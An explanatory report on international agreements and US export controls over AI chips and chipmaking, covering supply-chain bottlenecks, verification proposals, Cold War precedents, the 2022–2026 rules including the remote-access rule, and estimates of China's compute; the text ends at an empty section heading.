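# International agreements on AI chips and chip manufacturing as a means of making AI development safer

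## How AI chips are made and why they can be controlled

States use international agreements on AI chips to decide who may make, buy and use the processors that train and run advanced AI systems. Some export arrangements already work this way, but the more ambitious designs are only proposals. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that AI models need, and the most capable models need tens of thousands of these chips. Only a few companies in a few countries can make them, and some governments have used that bottleneck to keep AI chips from their rivals. Researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have asked whether the bottleneck could also be used to slow or supervise AI development. Using control over chips and computing power to regulate AI is called compute governance. "Compute" means the amount of calculation that an AI system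 uses or has available.

If the United States and China agreed not to train models beyond a fixed size, each would want to check that the other was complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how they could. Both sides would declare their AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras so that no chip could leave unnoticed. Sites with too little equipment to matter would be exempt from further checks. At the other sites, operators would log what the chips did, and inspectors would test the logs until the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

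The two governments would also have to monitor the factories, because a count of existing chips is of little use if new ones can reach secret sites. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run across many smaller sites, and partly because the supply chain from factory to data centre is narrow. They concede that most of the technical methods they list need years of development, but they think inspectors with enough physical access could do much of the work in the meantime.

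### How to measure training

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers called weights. During training, chips repeatedly run the model on data, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly. Each arithmetic operation in this process is called a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, just as miles measure the length of a journey and miles per hour measure the speed of a car.

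Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2, a model of 2019, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times as much. The link between such totals and a stock of chips is a single division:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × fraction of peak speed achieved)

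Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a cluster achieves 40 percent of its peak speed, a plausible figure for a large run, 10,000 H100s would complete a GPT-4-sized run in about 58 days. A single H100 would need nearly 1,600 years. The same 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, that required companies to notify the government of runs above that size. An inspector who knows how many chips a party has can therefore work out how fast that party could break a limit on training.

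Chips differ in speed, and each new generation is faster, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, because a chip's speed depends on the number format. The conversion also leaves out how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, which can limit a large training run more than arithmetic speed does.

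Electricity use is an even rougher guide to computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. For a possible training run in 2030, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, Belfield assumes tens of millions of H100-equivalents running on 5 gigawatts, or at most half a kilowatt each. As chips become more efficient, a facility can get more computing power from the same electricity supply.

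Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it also takes computation. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does, but popular models answer so many requests that, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, inference accounts for most AI compute. They cite a figure of 90 percent from Amazon's cloud business. Training and inference use largely the same chips, so it is impossible to tell from the number of chips alone whether a party with a large declared stock is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

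Training a frontier model takes a large concentration of chips, but anyone with a copy of the finished model can run it on relatively few, so control over chips is strongest before a dangerous model exists. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI cannot replace rules on its development, because thieves or hostile states could run stolen copies where no regulator would find them.

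### From design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company that designs AI chips but owns no chip factories, held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in the years before 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. It now faces serious competition from AMD, which sells a rival line, and from its own customers Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own data centres. Designers' orders with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC roughly indicate their relative size. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's most advanced capacity, with Amazon gaining. For 2027, the research firm DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, whose orders are rising with Google's own chips, to take 18 percent of the wafers that TSMC's customers want for AI packaging (393,000 of 2.165 million). Substitutes for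 Nvidia's designs therefore exist, and a well-funded newcomer could probably produce another within a few years, but it would still have to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

A chip factory, or fab, prints the chip's design onto a silicon wafer layer by layer, by shining light through a patterned mask or reflecting light off it. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print with it. The technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a competitor starting today would probably need well over a decade, even knowing that it can be done. Fabs can print fairly fine patterns with older machines by exposing the wafer repeatedly, as Chinese fabs have done, but this is considerably less efficient.

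TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, dominates fabrication. The market tracker TrendForce compiled the following shares of revenue from all types of contract chipmaking. The annual figures come from Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) and the quarterly ones from The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

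| Company | Home | 2024 | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 64.4% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 9.4% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| SMIC | China | 5.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| UMC | Taiwan | 5.2% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

These numbers understate TSMC's hold on AI chips, because they include the simple chips that go into cars and chargers. Koopmanschap and Barten credit TSMC with almost all production of the most advanced processors. Samsung's row is the best evidence of how long it would take to replace TSMC. Samsung has the money, the experience and the EUV machines, yet it has lost more than a third of its share since 2024. Market Business News reported in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* that TSMC spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. That is almost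 as much as its four nearest competitors together would bring in over a year at their spring rate of sales. A company without EUV machines would also have to wait for a substitute for them.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips mounted close to the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *global dram and hbm market share* (the shares add up to more than 100 because of rounding). Samsung's share had been 15 percent a year earlier, so an established memory maker can evidently take much of a competitor's business within a year. Increasing the total supply takes longer, since the industry's main new memory plants will not start production until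 2028, according to *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

A company outside the three would need longer, and the most likely newcomer is China's CXMT. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking DRAM chips, and CXMT took 9 percent of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Counterpoint expects that share to shrink as the Korean makers begin to ship their next generation of high-bandwidth memory.

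Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one finished chip. TSMC's method, CoWoS, lays them side by side on a thin base that carries thousands of fine connections between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large processors with eight stacks of memory this way, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* explains. DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027 and TSMC to package 85.8 percent of them, according to *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

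Packaging is the manufacturing step at which TSMC's lead looks least secure. Industry estimates have TSMC's own monthly capacity growing from 106,000 wafers in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, which suggests that packaging equipment is far easier to obtain than an EUV machine, even with delivery times of up to eight months. Intel has a competing method, which DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use for some chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to adopt in 2028. However, 聯合新聞網's *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年* reports that TrendForce expects TSMC's method to remain the standard until 2028 because it is more mature and has a lower defect rate. A capable competitor might therefore need two or three years to catch up. The erosion of TSMC's lead matters less for an agreement between states than for TSMC, because packaging is spreading to more companies but not to more governments. Intel and the packaging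 firm Amkor are American, and ASE, the other large alternative, is Taiwanese.

Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, then mount the packaged chips on boards, put the boards in servers and wire the servers into racks. This work requires large plants and reliable suppliers, but no machine that only one company sells, so another electronics manufacturer could probably take it over in a year or two. The racks go to a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and the network that lets thousands of chips work on one task. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market for this capacity outside China. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only around 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, in 2023. But any country with money and spare electricity can build one within a few years, and many are doing so.

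The bottlenecks therefore lie upstream, in EUV machines, fabrication and memory. Belfield compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear industry. Each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three. He names five places that matter: the United States and its allies or partners Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Writing in 2024, he judged that a fully independent supply chain elsewhere was years if not decades away.

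### Four properties that make compute governable

The standard argument for chips as a point of control comes from Sastry and colleagues, who say that compute has four properties that other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings with conspicuous cooling equipment and a heavy draw of electricity. Small facilities are much harder to spot.
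- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by pulling the plug. A chip also has a finite capacity, and while one user occupies it another cannot.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, and so estimate what a given stock could train.
- **Concentration of the supply chain.** A handful of companies control several steps of production, and newcomers cannot quickly add to the supply.

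They then rated the other ingredients, and the finished model, on the same scale:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

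The ratings are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, but the contrast behind them is hard to dispute. Data and algorithms are information. Once someone has published a method, anyone can copy it almost for free, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA. The weights of a trained model are also information. Few companies can produce a frontier model, hence the "high" in the last column, but its weights are a file that can be stolen. Once a model is trained, the developer's computer security therefore matters more than any register of chips.

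Chips are also easier to regulate because the dangerous kind is rare. Belfield, drawing on his earlier work with Sastry and colleagues, estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up under 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. An agreement could therefore cover them without restricting the chips in phones, cars and office computers.

Each of the properties has a weakness. Excludability gives control to whoever physically holds the chip, but a customer in one country can rent chips in another and use them over the network, so a rule that covers only the movement of hardware across borders misses remote access. Quantifiability applies to the hardware, but governments worry about what a model can do, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Concentration of production lets the countries that have it put pressure on others, but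 each use of that pressure gives the others a stronger reason to build their own factories. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and add that badly designed controls could expose trade secrets, intrude on privacy and concentrate power in the hands of those who run them. They argue that governments could control compute if they chose to, but say they differ significantly among themselves on which controls would be desirable.

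### Three kinds of agreement

States can put this control to use in three ways, which ask quite different things of their members.

- A **supplier agreement** asks the countries that produce chips, or the machines for making them, to deny these goods to others.
- An **access-for-inspection agreement** asks the countries that want chips to accept inspections and rules of use in return for receiving them.
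- A **mutual-limit agreement** asks rivals to restrict their own production, stocks or use of chips.

The bargain between the United States and China sketched earlier is a mutual-limit agreement. Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" is an access-for-inspection agreement. Members would export advanced chips in quantity only to states that an international agency had found to be following common safety rules. He thinks the threat of exclusion would work because chips become outdated so quickly. A state excluded from the agreement could use its existing chips for a while, but within a few years it could no longer compete at the frontier.

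The narrow supply chain helps the three kinds of agreement to different degrees. Five governments could run a supplier agreement on their own, and they could also set the terms of access for most importers. A mutual limit needs the rival's consent, which the narrow supply chain does not by itself secure. It does make such a limit easier to check, because inspectors would have few factories to watch.

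An agreement can take more than one legal form. A binding treaty, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that Belfield uses as a model, creates obligations under international law, usually after national parliaments have approved it. An informal arrangement creates no such obligations, and is quicker to set up but easier to ignore. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods and promise to control them, but each applies its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

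The United States issued its export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022 largely on its own authority rather than through an international agreement, and it can tighten or drop them in the same way. But the EUV machines come from the Netherlands, most of the advanced processors from Taiwan and most of the high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, so the United States needed those governments, and Japan's, to cooperate for the rules to be effective.

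## Agreements among chip-making countries since 1949

The United States had long run export controls jointly with its allies. In 1949 it and several Western European governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep arms and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom met in Paris and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and all of NATO except Iceland. It was based on an informal understanding rather than a treaty.

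CoCom's members agreed unanimously on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and each undertook not to sell listed items to communist countries. A government that wanted to make an exception for a sensitive item had to ask the committee, and any other member could veto the sale. The industrial list included chips and computers. From 1991 CoCom graded computers by a score that combined their operations per second with the length of the numbers they worked on. US officials now grade AI chips by a score built from the same two quantities.

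CoCom had no inspectors and no power to punish anyone, so each member policed its own exporters. In a 1951 law, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents generally waived the penalty. The United States also could not always get other members to go along with it. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter rules that CoCom members had applied to China since the Korean War, and most of the others did the same.

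The best-known breach of CoCom's controls came in the 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, shipped large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. The Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. CoCom had no chance to veto the sale because nobody had asked for an exception. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese government that it was selling a simpler, unrestricted model. A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in late 1985, but Japan's trade ministry at first accepted the company's denial. Japan prosecuted only in 1987, after American officials pressed the matter.

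Two Toshiba Machine executives received suspended sentences. The heaviest penalty came in 1988, when Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. That ban was imposed under one member's national law and had no basis in CoCom's own rules. Analysts still disagree about how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, which had begun to build quieter submarines before the machines arrived.

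### Why Wassenaar could not carry the chip controls

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. It has no declared adversary and aims to prevent build-ups of arms and sensitive goods that could destabilise any region. Members update their common lists by consensus, so any one of them can block a new item. Each state decides for itself whether to license a sale, whereas in CoCom a single member could block another's sale. A government that refuses a sale of a listed item notifies the others, but they can still allow it.

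ASML needs a Dutch licence to export its EUV machines because they are on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. The Dutch government has withheld that licence for China since 2019, under American pressure. Its Wassenaar membership gave it a legal basis for refusing but did not require it to.

The Wassenaar Arrangement was too weak for the controls that the United States wanted after 2022. Russia, by then a target of Western chip sanctions, could block any addition to the arrangement's control list. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a member. Even if every member had agreed to list a new chip or machine, each could still have sold it to China.

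Some governments therefore began to coordinate outside the arrangement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a US rule from September 2024 that placed worldwide controls on quantum computers, tools for making advanced chips and a new type of transistor. The rule also created a licence exception, called "implemented export controls", that lets countries with equivalent controls receive the listed goods from the United States without individual licences. This method needs no vote or secretariat, and a state that declines to take part cannot delay the others.

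### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

In September 1986, while CoCom was still running, the United States and Japan signed the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement. It was specifically about chips, but the reasons for it were commercial. In the mid-1980s Japanese companies produced most of the world's DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, and American producers accused them of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home.

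Under the 1986 US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement, the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company's chips from that company's costs and revised it every quarter. Japan's trade ministry monitored the prices of chips going to the United States and to other countries, and pressed manufacturers to produce less. A confidential side letter recorded the American expectation that foreign companies would win about 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years.

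In April 1987 President Reagan concluded that Japan had not kept the agreement and imposed tariffs of 100 percent on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. He lifted some of the tariffs later that year, after dumping in other countries had subsided. The rest, which he had tied to sales in Japan, remained in place until 1991.

The European Community complained that the two governments were raising the price it paid for chips. In 1988 a panel under the GATT, the trade treaty of the time, found that Japan's monitoring of exports to other countries amounted to an illegal restriction. South Korean manufacturers, which were not bound by the agreement, used the high prices to expand.

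Japan raised the prices of its chips but did not deny them to anyone, so the agreement is not really a supplier agreement. Still, it is good evidence that officials can monitor a chip industry company by company when few companies make the product. It also suggests that producers outside an agreement will take business from those inside it. This is a smaller danger for AI chips today only because so few outsiders can make them.

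### The American controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued rules requiring licences to send powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese fabs. They did not cover older kinds of chip.

The United States needed other governments' help to make these rules fully effective, but it could apply them to some foreign-made goods under its own law. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the item need not contain American parts or pass through the United States. TSMC's fabs use American equipment, so BIS can require a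 licence for an AI chip shipped from Taiwan to China.

BIS extended this authority in December 2024. Listed foreign chipmaking machines now needed an American licence for shipment to China if they contained any US-origin chip, and BIS presumed that they all did. It exempted machines shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not those from South Korea or Taiwan. Governments could therefore keep American officials out of their companies' licensing by imposing their own controls. In the same package, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 names to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

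Japan and the Netherlands had adopted those controls after talks in Washington in January 2023. The three governments have never published what they agreed, so outsiders can only infer it from the national measures that followed. In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the best of the generation before EUV. Neither law named China. In October BIS tightened its own equipment rules, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

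This understanding is the closest equivalent to CoCom for chips, but it is much looser. Each government keeps its own list, licenses its own exporters and can change its policy without asking the others. Because the text is unpublished, legislators and companies also cannot use it to hold a government to its commitments. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* mentions proposals in the US Senate to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

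### Where BIS draws the line for chips

The 2022 limit for AI chips combined arithmetic speed with the speed of a chip's connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its best chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

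An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), a chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", roughly the TPP per square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92. The density test stops a company from replacing one forbidden chip with several small, equally efficient ones.

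Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under these limits. It has a TPP of about 2,400 and a density of about 3, but its fast memory makes it well suited to running finished models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

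The H200 decision went much further, because that chip has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 percent share. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review. The change covered the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, if they were already on sale in the United States. Suppliers also had to limit their volume to China to half of what they sold to American customers. US allies had no vote on the decision, whereas any CoCom member could have vetoed the sale of such a chip.

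### The AI Diffusion Rule

Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to regulate the spread of AI chips worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could receive chips freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. All other countries would receive a limited supply. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default allocation as 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could obtain up to twice as much by making security commitments to Washington.

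A company could also apply for approval to build data centres abroad on a large scale. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), operators with the broadest authorisation would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. Small buyers needed no licence for chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s.

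The rule covered models as well as chips. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But companies and partner governments objected strongly to the whole rule, and in May 2025, when most of its obligations were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. BIS did not issue a replacement for the next year and a half.

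### The rule of November 2026

During that gap, Chinese companies could rent access in neighbouring countries to chips they could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to receive advanced chips, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). However, the guidance concerned exports of hardware, and companies that rent computing power over a network do not receive any.

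On 16 November 2026 the US government made public an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50). An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. This one took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text.

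Its main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence for sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach it sooner. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the smallest number of each that exceeds the threshold:

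| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's. The Diffusion Rule had let a single buyer import more than twice that much computing power each year without a licence. A data centre could still serve small Chinese customers, but it could hardly serve one that wanted to train a leading model.

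An operator cannot avoid the rule just by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", sites that share resources and workloads over a network. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of a dozen unrelated providers and use them together for a single training run. The sites would probably count as linked, but BIS would have to discover the connection.

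The rule makes the exporter responsible for much of that investigation. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will exceed the threshold, and under US export law "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. To show that it lacked such knowledge, it must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), extends the requirement to intermediaries, such as a Singaporean customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

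The obligation continues after delivery, so an operator needs authorisation if it starts using chips it already has to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres already doing so had 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. The rule also exempts capacity that serves only systems for ranking or recommending products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement.

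Separate provisions deal with smuggling and with chips designed by Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips for any use to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but Morrison Foerster lists only the other five countries as newly covered.

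The rule gives contract manufacturers such as TSMC fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unfamiliar designer is not a controlled AI chip. This is meant to keep Chinese designs out of foreign fabs, but it also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot obtain the easier "authorized" status and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

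The legal basis for regulating remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate such services. The bill passed the House but has not become law. BIS asserts that a 2023 rule already required a licence whenever a restricted company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that read that rule differently to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable, and the 2009 and 2014 advice gives companies a good argument against them.

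The threatened penalties may matter more to other governments than the legal theory. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences. The aid law of 1951 worked in much the same way, making US aid conditional on the recipient's trade policy.

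As of early December, the law firms' accounts, including Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026), mentioned no amendment. The Commerce Department took one related step on 23 November, adding the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

### Pax Silica

Alongside these controls, the State Department has been building a coalition called Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel among the founding members. The department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. The obvious example is China's dominance in refining rare earths, metals that many electronics need.

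In November 2026, within days of the new BIS rule, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, the signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. They also want to protect the ports, energy supplies and computer networks that the supply chain depends on.

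The declaration appears to be a non-binding political commitment. VOA describes promises to cooperate, but no duty to refuse a particular sale, no vote on members' exports and no penalty for failing to cooperate. The binding rules remain in national law, and membership does not exempt countries from them. Singapore signed in the same month that BIS began to require licences for chips going there, and Israel's chip designers now have to seek special approval.

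Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, did not sign. The signatories can cooperate on minerals, investment and smuggling without them, but cannot by themselves control who makes advanced chips.

The reported commitments also don't address dangerous behaviour by AI systems. The security measures protect the technology from thieves and hostile states, but they don't require members to test their own models, limit training or report accidents. The United States was separately pursuing an exchange of safety warnings with China, which was not a member and objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

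### Security aims and safety aims

Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) records that BIS justified the 2022 controls as a way to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons, make faster military decisions and commit human-rights abuses. The official aims had changed little by November 2026. BIS spoke of technology that foreign actors could use against US national security. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the Commerce Department's rule as protection for America's lead in the AI race.

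A safety argument has since been added to these aims. It concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which may then speed up the next round. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* attributes the argument to the AI company Anthropic and to many advocates of tighter controls. They reason that if AI systems that build their own successors are dangerous enough to justify slowing down, the United States can risk slowing down only if China is slowed as well. Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang and others reply that self-improvement is a normal step in AI development and that tighter controls would only hasten China's independence from American chips.

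People who hold the security view and people who hold the safety view can support the same export rule but want different things from it. The first group wants a larger American lead. The second considers the lead useful only if American developers use some of it for testing and caution, which no US control requires. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights, the only provision that covered models based on the size of their training run. It also does not restrict computing power inside the United States. A company there can train a model of any size, and section 744.24 does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips.

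## What export controls on chips have achieved

People who support the export controls, whether for security or for safety, assume that the controls hold back Chinese AI by limiting its computing power. China has far less computing power than the United States, but it is hard to say how much of the gap the controls have caused, because nobody can observe what China would have bought and built without them.

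### How much compute China has

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips that Chinese companies use. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. The total includes chips that the companies bought legally, smuggled in, obtained from Chinese makers or rented abroad.

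A second analyst at ChinaTalk, working independently from demand, estimated that China's AI services needed 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve customers are in use perhaps 55 percent of the time, which raises the number to 431,000, and training adds another 128,000. The analyst then assumed that only 20 percent of all Chinese-held chips are in use at any moment, and so also arrived at a total of 2.8 million. The match between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analyst thought anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

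China's stock has grown since then. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated it at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

Customs and production data allow a rough comparison between China and the United States. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China made itself.

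Some published ratios are larger because they compare other things. The leading American AI companies have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent, according to an Institute for Progress estimate reported by ChinaTalk. The Institute for Progress also calculated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage in compute produced in 2026. If the controls worked perfectly, the ratio between the two countries' total stocks would move towards that range as older chips went out of use. Still, Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months, so the gap in ability is not as large as the gap in compute.

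### What China can make for itself

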